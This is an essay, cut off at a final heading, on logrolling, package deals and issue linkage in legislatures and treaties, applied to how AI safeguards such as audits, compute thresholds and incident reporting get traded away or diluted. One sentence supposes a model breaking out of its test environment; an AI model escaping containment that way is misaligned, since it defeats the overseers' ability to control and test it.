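# Issue linkage and logrolling in the politics of AI safety rules

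## How lawmakers and states trade one rule for another

Lawmakers often settle a dispute over one rule by tying it to another, and they have begun to do this with rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose one group of senators wants independent auditors to examine the most capable AI models. A second group doubts the audits are worthwhile but badly wants one national AI law instead of a different law in every state. Neither group has a majority, but if each votes for the other's measure, both pass, and the country gains audits and loses some state laws. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the audits still require after negotiation and on what the state laws would have done.

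Americans call such a deal logrolling. Each lawmaker backs a measure they care little about, or mildly oppose, to win support for one they value more. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, traced political uses of the word back to 1812 and found them uniformly disapproving. Still, the practice is not rare. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of the theory, quote Arthur Bentley's 1908 remark that Congress had never legislated in any other way.

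Issue linkage makes agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. The term is mostly used for relations between governments, which have no common legislature and can each say no. A package deal is a set of measures that the parties must adopt or reject as a whole.

In a legislature the package is usually a single bill. A rider is a provision that lawmakers attach to a bill on another subject, called the vehicle. The best vehicle is a must-pass bill, one that lawmakers are under strong pressure to pass, such as the annual US defence authorisation. If the defence bill is worth +10 to a senator and the rider is worth −4, she votes for the whole bill, and the rider's sponsors don't have to persuade her of its merits.

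Lawmakers can also add a provision to a bill to make it fail, which is called a killer amendment. Suppose a bill is worth +3 to legislator A, +1 to B and −4 to C, and would pass by two votes to one. C proposes an amendment worth +2 to A, −2 to B and −1 to C. A votes for the amendment because A likes it, and C does so to defeat the bill, despite disliking the amendment. The amended bill is now worth −1 to B, who votes against it, and it fails. A could have prevented this by voting against the amendment, but it is hard to explain to constituents a vote against something A wanted.

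A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the law. A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal, and a party with a good fallback can hold out for more. A side payment is a benefit, such as money, technology or market access, that one party gives another in return for its consent.

A safeguard here is a specific duty or power meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing, audits, incident reporting or a power to order correction. Many safeguards apply only to frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Laws often identify these models by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor lets states require more than the federal rule, while a federal ceiling forbids it. Dilution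 occurs when a safeguard loses force, which can happen without anyone voting against it.

### Two bills, three votes

In a legislature of three members who decide by majority, bill X is worth +5 to A, −2 to B and −1 to C, compared with current law. Bill Y is worth −2 to A, +5 to B and −1 to C. If each member votes on each bill in their own interest, both bills fail by two votes to one, although each would have raised the members' combined total by 2. If A promises to vote for Y and B promises to vote for X, both bills pass.

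| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bill passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pass, C loses 1 on each | +3 | +3 | −2 | +4 |
| Both pass, C loses 5 on each | +3 | +3 | −10 | −4 |

The last row changes only C's losses. A and B have the same gains and losses as before, so they make the same trade, but this time it leaves the three worse off in total. The trade lowers the total whenever C loses more than 3 on each bill, and A and B have no reason to find out whether C does.

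The long debate about logrolling is mostly about which of those two rows is more common. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) made the classic case for logrolling in "Simple Majority Voting", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. A plain majority vote gives a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter equal weight. They imagined a national referendum to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. They thought it might pass with 51 per cent mildly in favour, but that Congress would never pass it, because the threatened members would offer their votes on other matters to stop it. On their account, trading changes the result only when a minority feels more strongly than the majority.

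The same chapter also makes the case against vote trading. It describes a township where a hundred farmers vote on repairs to local roads. Four or five farmers live along each road, and everyone's taxes pay for every repair. If the farmers vote on each repair separately, none passes. So they trade votes, and each needs only 50 partners for a majority. Each farmer weighs the benefit to his own road against his share of the repairs he has promised to support, and ignores what the other 49 farmers pay. Since every farmer does this with a slightly different set of partners, the township repairs all its roads to a higher standard, and at greater expense, than the farmers living along them would choose if they considered the full cost.

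As Casella and Macé explain, Riker and Brams's model implies that a farmer or a senator can join such a trade only by giving up a pivotal vote, one that changes the result on some measure. A member whose vote on the defence bill nobody needs has nothing to offer in return for an AI audit, however strongly they want one.

### When everybody trades

A single vote trade can hurt people outside it, and a series of trades can hurt everyone, including the traders. Riker and Brams described this paradox. In a simplified version, three legislators sponsor two bills each. Every bill is worth +3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others, so all six would fail without trades.

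A and B trade first, each voting for one of the other's bills. Both gain 1 (+3 from their own bill, −2 from the other's), and C drops to −4. C then trades with A on the same terms, which leaves A at +2 and both B and C at −3. B and C each have one bill left, and each gains 1 by trading. All six bills have now passed, and every legislator is at −2. Each trade made sense for the pair who made it. Refusing would not have helped anyone either, since B would have stayed at −3 by refusing the last trade.

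Riker and Brams's own example has six proposals that would all pass without any trading.

| Legislator | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Logrolling can block laws as readily as it can pass them. In one example with three legislators, legislator 2 mildly wants bill X and strongly opposes bill Y, while legislator 3 mildly wants Y and strongly opposes X. They agree to defeat both, which raises each of their payoffs from +2 to +4 and lowers legislator 1's to −4. Legislator 1 then makes a similar deal with legislator 2 to defeat W and Z, and another with legislator 3 to defeat T and V. No bill passes, and all three legislators end at 0, when each would have had +2 without any trades.

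Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a society but that systematic trading may not be. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found the same kind of paradox where decisions need unanimity, so giving every member a veto does not remove the problem.

In both examples, the three legislators could in principle meet and cancel all their trades. Casella and Macé report a 2019 proof by Casella and Palfrey that, if groups of any size may trade, there is always some sequence of trades that ends in an arrangement that no group wants to leave and that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody. The second condition still allows a net loss. The outcome in which A and B each have +3 and C has −10 meets it, since every alternative is worse for A or for B.

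The outcome also depends on who writes the package. In Câmara and Eguia's 2017 model, which the same review describes, an agenda setter writes it. In a real legislature, this might be a party leader or a committee chair. If three issues are each worth +3 to one member and −2 to the other two, each fails alone. A single bill containing all three would leave every member at −1, so it fails as well. But the agenda setter can cut each issue in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different issues. The bill that joins half of issue 1 to half of issue 2 is worth +0.5 to members 1 and 2 and −2 to member 3, so it passes by two to one. The other two bills pass in the same way, so all three issues become law in full and every member ends up at −1.

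### Bargains between governments

Agreements between governments usually need everyone's consent, so an outsider in C's position can at least refuse. But a deal on a single issue often leaves some government worse off, and that government vetoes it.

Suppose two states are negotiating over AI. International inspection of large training runs is worth +6 to the first state and −4 to the second, which has more to hide or less to fear. Access to advanced chips is worth −3 to the first, which makes them, and +5 to the second. If the measures are considered separately, the second state vetoes inspections and the first vetoes chip sales. Together they are worth +3 to the first state and +1 to the second, so both can sign. Cash payments could also have secured agreement, but *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of the economic models, notes that governments rarely pay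 each other outright for this kind of thing. Linkage takes the place of the payment. Vaaßen, in a later paper on linkage, interprets the article that began this line of theory, *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett 1979), in the same way.

Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or widen the room for agreement, but can also shrink or destroy it. If the second state adds a demand worth +1 to itself and −4 to the first, the first state's total falls from +3 to −1, and the whole deal fails, including the inspections.

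The order of negotiation also matters. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries bargain over trade and pollution. Exporters of pollution-intensive goods want a binding promise of free trade before talks on pollution begin, because free trade commits them to polluting more, which improves their fallback position in those talks. Importers of those goods want to settle both issues at once. The same reasoning applies to the two states above. If the second state gets its chips first, it would then lose 4 by admitting inspectors, so it has no reason to let them in.

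No court can force a state to honour an AI treaty, so the agreement lasts only while each side expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of training runs and to share reports of AI incidents. A government that breaks the limit gains 10 at once and loses 6 in future cooperation on training, so it will break the limit. A government that hides its incident reports gains 2 and loses 8, so it keeps sharing, with 6 to spare. Now suppose they link the two promises, so that a breach of either ends cooperation on both. Breaking the limit alone then gains 10 and loses 14, and breaking both promises gains 12 and loses 14. Both promises hold, whereas without the link only the one on incident reports would.

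Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, shows that when governments have more enforcing power than they need to sustain cooperation on one issue, linking lets them use the excess on an issue that has too little. He calls this excess "slack enforcing power". On this basis he favours one grand agreement over many small ones in most of the cases he considers. His model leaves out the costs of negotiating and running such a complicated agreement, which is a large omission.

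Pooled enforcement also needs issues that differ. If both promises were like the training limit, a government that cheated on both would gain 20 and lose 12, so the linked treaty would fail as the separate ones did. If both were like incident reporting, the link would be unnecessary. Bernheim and Whinston proved the general point in 1990 for firms that collude in several markets. Conconi's version for governments is that linking issues adds nothing when the governments are alike and the issues are alike and do not affect each other.

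Linkage has a drawback even when it works. Limão (2005), in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies*, found that linking two policies a government values independently strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the one that was easier to enforce. The example above shows a related danger. Each government lost 6 more than it gained by breaking the promise to share incident reports, but loses only 2 more than it gains by breaking the linked treaty. If a technical advance raises the gain from breaking the training limit from 10 to 13, a government that breaks both promises gains 15 and loses 14. The treaty then fails and ends the sharing of incident reports, which would have survived without the link.

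Economists describe a third use for linkage, which is to get countries to join an agreement. Conconi, following a classification by Maggi, calls this participation linkage. Some agreements benefit all countries, including those that don't sign, so countries prefer to stay out and free-ride. Others, such as trade agreements, can limit their benefits to members. Tying the first kind to the second should draw countries in. AI seems to offer such a pair, since one country's care in training dangerous systems also protects its neighbours, while a chip supplier can refuse to sell to a customer. But Conconi and Perroni showed in 2002 that requiring countries to join both agreements or neither can also hinder cooperation. In their model of trade and pollution, this tends to happen when compliance is expensive and a country outside the environmental agreement could not free-ride much anyway, because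 staying out of both agreements then becomes attractive.

### Conditions for a good trade

The first requirement for a trade is unequal intensity, meaning that each party gives up something it cares little about for something it cares a great deal about. A and B could trade because each gained 5 from their own bill and lost only 2 from the other's. If a package contains one measure for each of n members, and each member gains G from their own measure and loses L from each of the others, then all of them gain from passing it only if G is greater than (n − 1) × L. With losses of 2, G must be above 4 for three members and above 18 for ten. This makes large packages of narrow benefits hard to justify, though they may still be easy to pass.

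Not every linkage is an exchange of this kind. Tollison and Willett thought that most of the well-known proposals of their day came from states trying to extend their power from one field into another, and they showed that mutual gain was also a possible motive. A state under pressure and a state making a sensible swap both end up signing an agreement, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of what each side would do without one.

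Promises must also be credible. Buchanan and Tullock thought logrolling was pervasive wherever a fairly small number of people vote openly on a series of measures. A secret ballot discourages it because nobody can check whether the other party kept the deal. Even when votes are open, someone can break a deal. In the earlier example, A and B are about to pass bills X and Y. C can offer to vote for X if A drops Y, which gives A +5 instead of +3 and leaves C better off than if both bills passed. B, now at −2, proposes to C that they vote down everything, which both prefer. Then A returns to B with the original offer, and the three are back where they started.

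A package deal stops the cycle by putting X and Y in one bill, so members must accept both or neither. Without a package, the trade holds only if members care about their reputations. Casella and Macé cite a model by Carrubba and Volden in which patient legislators keep their word because they will need one another's votes again. In laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, participants showed only partial good faith of this kind, and measures voted on early did better than those voted on late.

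The harm to outsiders must be small, but the traders have little reason to check whether it is. This harm is the difference between the two rows for C. Unanimity protects only the states taking part in the negotiation. Conconi gives an example, again from Limão, in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a motive to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because the small country will concede more to keep its lower tariffs when the gap is wider.

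Finally, the parties must be able to understand the deal. Six proposals that can each pass or fail have 64 possible combined outcomes, and ten have 1,024. Sebenius warned that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the need for information can upset simple calculations about adding another issue. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit him and Tollison and Willett with stressing that linkage raises the cost of negotiating.

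Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments define issues, and so what they can link, by what they know and want at the time. Both change, so a package can come too early. Haas judged that the Law of the Sea negotiators had made a "premature" package out of concerns that had little in common except the ocean, though the blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) rejects this. Haas's concern has some force for AI, where governments may be trading things whose value neither side can yet estimate.

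### AI safeguards as something to trade

These conditions come from research on roads, tariffs and pollution, but they also suggest some reasons why an AI safeguard may do badly in a trade.

One reason lawmakers trade away AI audit requirements is that the beneficiaries are diffuse. An audit that prevents an accident protects millions of people slightly, and none of them will know it did. The cost falls on a handful of companies that know exactly how much it is. Buchanan and Tullock remarked of taxpayers that people most easily trade away their opposition to a measure when its cost seems slight and is hard to measure, and this applies here with little change. If a lawmaker gives up an audit requirement in exchange for a bridge or a broadband grant, constituents won't notice the missing requirement for years.

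The same imbalance can also help supporters of a safeguard. Companies that would bear a concentrated cost, or that badly want relief from state laws, will give up a lot to get what they want, so supporters who hold pivotal votes can demand large concessions. Whether they get them depends on what they have if negotiations fail. Supporters with strong state laws already in force lose little by walking away, while those with only a bill that will not pass are in a worse position.

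Technical wording is a second weakness. Few legislators can readily tell whether "serious incident" covers a model that broke out of its test environment, or what difference it makes to write 10^26 instead of 10^25. The people who draft the final text can therefore greatly change what each side gains while the announced terms stay the same. In the example of the two states, suppose the second quietly gets the inspections weakened by half, making them worth +3 to the first state and −2 to the second. The first state's total gain drops from +3 to 0, and the second state's rises from +1 to +3. Because the treaty still includes inspections, the first state may not discover for some time that it gained nothing by trading away its chips.

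The effects of a safeguard are also hard to observe, which brings back the problem of credible promises. It is easy to see whether a grant has arrived, and a ban on state laws can take effect the day the president signs it. But an audit regime needs an agency, a budget, trained auditors and a set of standards, and each of these gives somebody a chance to deliver less than they promised. So even when a package passes in a single vote, one side may get its part immediately while the other has to wait. The safeguard's supporters might reasonably insist that their concession take effect only when the safeguard does.

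Some safeguards should fare much better in trades than this. Duties that an outsider can check with a simple count or a date, such as publishing a safety plan or filing a report by the deadline, make firmer promises. Rules against a harm that voters can picture also make firmer promises, because a lawmaker who trades one away will hear about it. Big developers have little reason to resist a safeguard they already follow voluntarily, so its supporters may not have to give up much to get it, but it also changes less.

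### Forms of dilution

Suppose a law requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations to hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents within three days and carry out any correction the regulator orders. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue. Negotiators who want to weaken this law without being seen to kill it have six main ways to do so during drafting.

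Lawmakers can narrow a rule's scope so that, for example, auditors check only for biological weapons risks and not how the model behaves when it works unsupervised. They can raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which lets a company use ten times as much computation before any duty applies. Or they can exempt research, models whose weights anyone can download, or systems that a company uses only in-house. An exemption for in-house use would be a large one, because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

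Delay is the easiest concession to defend, since companies do need time to prepare. But delay weakens a rule more in AI than in most fields, because two years may cover several generations of models. Lawmakers can also renegotiate a postponed rule before it takes effect.

Lawmakers can reduce a penalty without removing it. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue is $1.5 billion. A flat maximum of $1 million is 1/1,500 of that, and less than many audits cost.

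The sixth way is weaker enforcement. A bill can say that the regulator "may" order a correction where an earlier draft said "shall", let the company certify its own compliance instead of requiring an auditor to do it, or create a duty without funding anyone to check it. In trade agreements, Conconi reports, provisions on investment and intellectual property, which large firms care about, are usually enforceable, while those on labour and the environment usually are not. In one study, 14 European Union agreements contained almost four times as many commitments beyond the scope of the World Trade Organization as 14 American ones, but with a good deal of what the researchers called "legal inflation", meaning obligations that nobody could enforce.

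The effects of compromises on different parts of a law multiply. If the final law reaches half the models it was meant to reach, its audits cover half the risks, and the regulator follows up half the breaches, the law does roughly an eighth of its original job, though each negotiator can truthfully say they only met the other side halfway. State legislatures can restore what Congress cut if the federal law sets a floor, but if it sets a ceiling, the gaps remain until Congress returns to the subject.

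## What package deals achieved before AI

A package deal has worked if its parts would have failed without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the deal, so they compare legislators who received a favour with legislators who didn't, or negotiations that included an extra offer with similar ones that didn't. The studies mostly support the idea that linkage helps people reach agreement. Few of them examine whether the agreements were any good, and the better evidence on that comes from a handful of treaties.

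### Buying votes in Congress and Brussels

In November 1985 Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the US House of Representatives, needed votes for a reform that would cut personal income tax rates, raise corporate rates and close loopholes. Hours before the committee voted, he telephoned members about tax breaks he had slipped into the bill for their districts, including stadiums in Cleveland and Miami, parking garages in Memphis and a hospital in Manhattan. Members who planned to vote against the bill got none. The reform became law despite opposition from powerful lobbies, and many people who despised the method admired the result.

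Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, argues from cases like this that leaders trade pork barrel projects for votes on national laws. A pork barrel project benefits one district at the expense of taxpayers everywhere. Buchanan and Tullock's farmers, by contrast, traded local roads for other local roads.

Evans tested whether leaders can win votes by giving legislators benefits for their constituents. She studied the federal highway bills of 1986–87 and 1991, the House vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Senate spending bills under both parties. In the highway cases, she found that committee leaders had directed projects to members whose votes they wanted, then checked whether those members voted with the leaders. A vote for final passage proves little, since almost any member will support a bill that funds a project at home. But her chapter *Highway Demonstration Projects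 and Voting on the Federal Highway Program* points out that a controversial bill must clear many obstacles before that vote, and support at those earlier stages is less certain. Evans concluded that the method works, though it has drawbacks, and that it can even draw members of the other party away from their own leaders.

A weakness of this comparison is that leaders choose which members receive projects. If they reward members who already agree with them, the projects will seem to have won votes that the leaders would have had anyway. If they concentrate on doubters, the projects will look less effective than they were. Still, in 1998 votes on transport projects, members were more likely to support the projects the more their own districts received, which suggests that they respond to the money.

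Winning votes this way also takes more favors over time. The highway bill of 1982 contained 10 special projects, the 1987 bill 152, the 1991 bill 538 and the 1998 bill about 1,850. Members who see colleagues rewarded for their votes have reason to ask for the same. Rostenkowski's method had another drawback, because each tax break opened a small loophole in a law that was supposed to close loopholes. A highway project uses up money but doesn't change the bill's other provisions.

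In the European Union, package deals are made between the Council of Ministers, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament, which represents voters. In the early 2000s the two had equal power over some laws, under a procedure called co-decision. On others, including farm policy, the Parliament could give only an opinion, which the Council had to wait for but could ignore. Kardasheva (2013), in *Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics*, examined all the EU legislation completed between May 1999 and April 2007, which came to 1,465 proposals and 2,369 issues in 19 policy areas. Package deals let the governments keep control of the money and get their laws on time. In exchange, the Parliament gained a say in some of the EU's most expensive policies.

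Kardasheva's (2009) doctoral thesis, based on the same proposals and five case studies, found that the institutions used package deals when a proposal distributed money and was urgent. Where the Parliament could only give an opinion, both packages and delay increased its influence. It could therefore bargain without a binding vote, because it could delay urgent laws.

Kardasheva's data cover only completed legislation, however, so they can show who gained influence from packages but not whether packages saved laws that would otherwise have failed. Packages also reduce scrutiny. In a 2013 blog post, she called package lawmaking less transparent and often frantic.

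Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter decides what each participant stands to gain and can add up the losses afterwards. Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey had small committees trade votes across several proposals. The votes ended up roughly at the stable outcomes their theory predicted, but the theory did less well at predicting the individual trades that led there.

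With Sébastien Turban, they also studied a single yes-or-no decision on which a majority and a minority disagreed and participants could buy and sell votes for money. When a leader on each side coordinated the trading, the minority won too rarely, but the group did better than without trading. In an open market, the minority won too often, and trading could leave the group worse off than a plain majority vote. Since the experimenters set the trading rules, the rules must have caused the difference, which makes this stronger evidence of cause than anything from Congress. But selling votes for cash on one question isn't quite logrolling, and the experiment had no outsiders for the trades to hurt.

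### Farm imports and military alliances

Farm trade is a hard test for linkage between governments, because farmers in rich countries are well organised and the consumers who would gain from imports are not. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, collected 156 negotiations between the United States and Japan and 114 between the United States and the EU, all over agricultural trade barriers from 1970 to 1999. Each case concerned a single product or group of products, such as beef. She rated each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and the strength of any link to industrial goods or services from zero to three. She then used an ordered probit model, a regression for ranked outcomes, to estimate how each feature of a negotiation affected the likelihood of liberalisation.

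| Feature of the negotiation | Japan: change in the chance of major liberalisation | EU: change in the chance of major liberalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to other sectors | +70 points | +41 points |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade law | +66 points | No significant effect |
| Formal complaint settled before a ruling | No significant effect | +24 points |
| Strongest US threat of retaliation | +38 points | No significant effect |

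Davis thinks linkage works by changing who lobbies. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, who ran the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), put every part of the Uruguay Round of trade talks into one draft text. Japan's exporters endorsed all of it at once and urged their government to be more flexible about farming, because they would now lose their own gains if the talks failed over rice. At a regional meeting in 1998, where each country could liberalise at its own pace, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses said little. According to Lee, American governments have long used linkage this way to widen support at home for trade deals.

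Most of the cases with the top score for linkage came from the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. These cases shared the same years, chief negotiators and world economy, so they are closer to one large observation than to 47 separate ones. The outcome scale is also generous, because it counts replacing a quota with a tariff as major liberalisation, however high the tariff. Schoppa notes in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of the book that grew out of this research, that the tariff Japan eventually set on rice was about 450 per cent.

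Schoppa's main objection is that powerful states choose whether to link. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, the European Community wanted lower industrial tariffs and no farm reform, and secured a deal that kept the two apart. In the Uruguay Round, the United States insisted on tying them together, this time with other farm exporters on its side. If a shift in bargaining power produced both the link and the concessions, the link itself may have had little effect. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), the published version of the study, Davis does examine why countries choose to link. She has also replied that a structure, once chosen, outlasts the balance of power that produced it. That seems right, but it remains unclear how much of the 70 points to attribute to bargaining power rather than to linkage.

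Europe also had its own reasons to reform. In reforms of 1991–92, the EU cut its guaranteed cereal prices by 29 per cent over three years and made larger farmers leave 15 per cent of their arable land idle, according to Paarlberg's *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round*. Paarlberg has cited cost-cutting as a major motive. Davis found no relation between the growth of the EU budget and its trade concessions, though she allows that budget pressure may have driven internal reforms.

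A study of linkage also needs to include failed negotiations, which leave no treaty to count. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, found them in diplomatic histories. His data cover 308 negotiations over European military alliances between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 ended without agreement. He matched negotiations that included an offer of trade concessions with similar ones that did not, based on features such as army size and the number of states negotiating. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have overlooked some offers in talks that collapsed, and after allowing for this, Poast estimated that the effect was at most 23 points.

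This evidence rests on very few offers, since only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer of any kind and only 12 of those concerned trade. For the years 1815 to 1859 the same method gave the opposite result, a fall of 51 points, which Poast advises readers to treat with great caution. He suggests that European governments placed little value on free trade until Britain and France signed their commercial treaty in 1860. Sceptics of linkage have another explanation, that an extra offer can look like a sign of weakness. Matching also can't rule out that diplomats offered trade when they already sensed a deal was close. According to an ISSF roundtable, Poast's later book focuses instead on whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives to an alliance.

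His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, also examined what happened after alliances were signed. It focuses on buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are risky to promise to defend. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than others, and their allies broke the terms less often. This is some of the only evidence that linking issues can help keep an agreement in force as well as secure it. But the allies who wanted to trade with a country may have been the ones who would have defended it anyway.

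### Nuclear inspections in exchange for nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known case of states accepting a technical safeguard as part of a bargain. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, but many other members think they have not kept that promise.

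Governments agreed the treaty before they settled how inspections would work. West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets. The standard agreement that IAEA members wrote in 1970 and 1971 therefore confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in facilities the government had declared. Inspectors checked the operator's records using their own measurements, seals and cameras. They aimed to notice in time if a country diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency put at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

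This amounted to an audit of declared material. It could reveal that some was missing, but it was nearly useless for finding an undeclared plant. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that power to look for a hidden site.

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the agency access to the whole country, and the agency's inspectors found a large weapons programme. Iraq had been enriching uranium in several ways, chiefly with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors visited. After invading Kuwait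 in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash effort to extract uranium for a bomb from its inspected reactor fuel, which it planned to do between inspections.

Article IV had helped to create the danger that Article III was supposed to contain. France and the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with research reactors and fuel, and foreign training had produced some of its scientists. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, particularly if they also faced security threats. When the benefit in a bargain increases the risk that the safeguard is meant to control, weakening the safeguard does more harm than it would in an ordinary trade.

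The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved, and its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which show whether anyone has enriched uranium there. Inspections shifted from checking that the declared material was all present to checking that the declaration was complete.

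But the protocol is voluntary. Members already had their rights under Article IV, so its supporters had nothing new to offer them, and countries such as Brazil and Egypt declined to accept more duties while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. More than 140 states have still brought it into force. Iran treated the protocol as one side of a trade. It applied the protocol without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

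It is hard to say how much the original bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, but many of the others had American protection or little interest in a bomb. Countries outside the treaty could also buy reactors, because until 1992 the main group of supplier countries did not require buyers to open their whole nuclear programme to inspection.

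### Trade bans and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out and free-riding on others' cuts. It required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop buying products that contained them. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could postpone their cuts by ten years.

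China and India still stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Each used very little CFC per person, but their refrigerator industries were growing fast enough to offset much of the reduction in other countries. Both had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, which weakened the effect of the trade ban. The grace period would only delay their need to buy substitutes from Western companies. They asked for money and technology instead.

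In London in June 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of converting factories. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this funding and on technology transfer. If the help didn't arrive, a country could give notice that it was unable to comply, and the others would hold off on enforcement while they considered the matter. This gave the recipients the kind of protection against uneven delivery that the traders in the previous section needed. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

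At the same meeting the members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, by 2000 in industrial countries and ten years later elsewhere. The safeguard became stricter even as the coalition grew.

The timing makes this the most convincing of the treaty cases. The members put a price on the consent of two named countries, and both then joined. The price was low because DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies with substitutes to sell stood to gain from a worldwide ban. A few hundred million dollars could speed a change that industry was already making, but it would have achieved much less if there had been no substitute for CFCs in refrigerators.

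The protocol also had the same weakness as the early nuclear inspections, because it relied on governments to report their own production and use. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. A year later another group traced 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. In this case anyone with a sensitive enough instrument could check compliance by sampling the air, without permission to enter a factory.

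### The Doha Round

The World Trade Organization (WTO), the successor to GATT, began the Doha Round in 2001 under a rule called the single undertaking. Members could put some early agreements into effect, but the rest would become final only when everything was agreed. The rule was meant to produce the kind of exchange that Davis had found in the Uruguay Round, in which one side made farm concessions and the other opened its industrial and service markets. Members planned to finish by 2005.

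According to Schoppa, a WTO meeting in Cancún in 2003 collapsed largely because rich countries would not offer enough on farming. Negotiators came much closer to a deal in Geneva in July 2008, when positions converged on 18 of the 20 topics listed by Pascal Lamy, the WTO's head. The nineteenth was a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India, with China's support, wanted a small surge to trigger it, and the United States wanted to require a much larger one. They could not agree, and because the single undertaking made all the topics part of one package, the other 18 failed too.

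In 2011 WTO ministers accepted that parts of the Doha agenda could move separately. A pact to simplify customs procedures followed in 2013, a ban on farm export subsidies in 2015 and an agreement on fishing subsidies in 2022. This is fair evidence that the package had been holding back measures that could pass alone. But India blocked the customs pact for several months in 2014 until it got assurances about its public food stocks, so a member could still link issues without a formal package.

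Still, the single undertaking may not be why the Doha Round failed. China had become a far larger exporter since the talks began, American businesses saw little to gain in the draft terms, and about 150 governments each had a veto. Governments have not reached a comprehensive agreement on the hardest subjects, domestic farm subsidies and industrial tariffs, by handling them separately either.

The Uruguay Round, like the Doha Round, was a single undertaking, but it succeeded. The difference was probably in what happened to countries that rejected the package. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and took their commitments into the new WTO. A country that rejected any part of the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world, whereas a country that rejected the Doha package kept everything it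 already had.

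## Broadband money in exchange for a halt to state AI laws

In June 2025 US senators also argued over how much money a state should lose if it refused the deal and kept enforcing its own AI laws. On one reading of the bill, Utah would have missed out on perhaps $4 million. On another, it could also have lost $317 million that the federal government had already set aside for internet connections there.

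### From a ban to a grant condition

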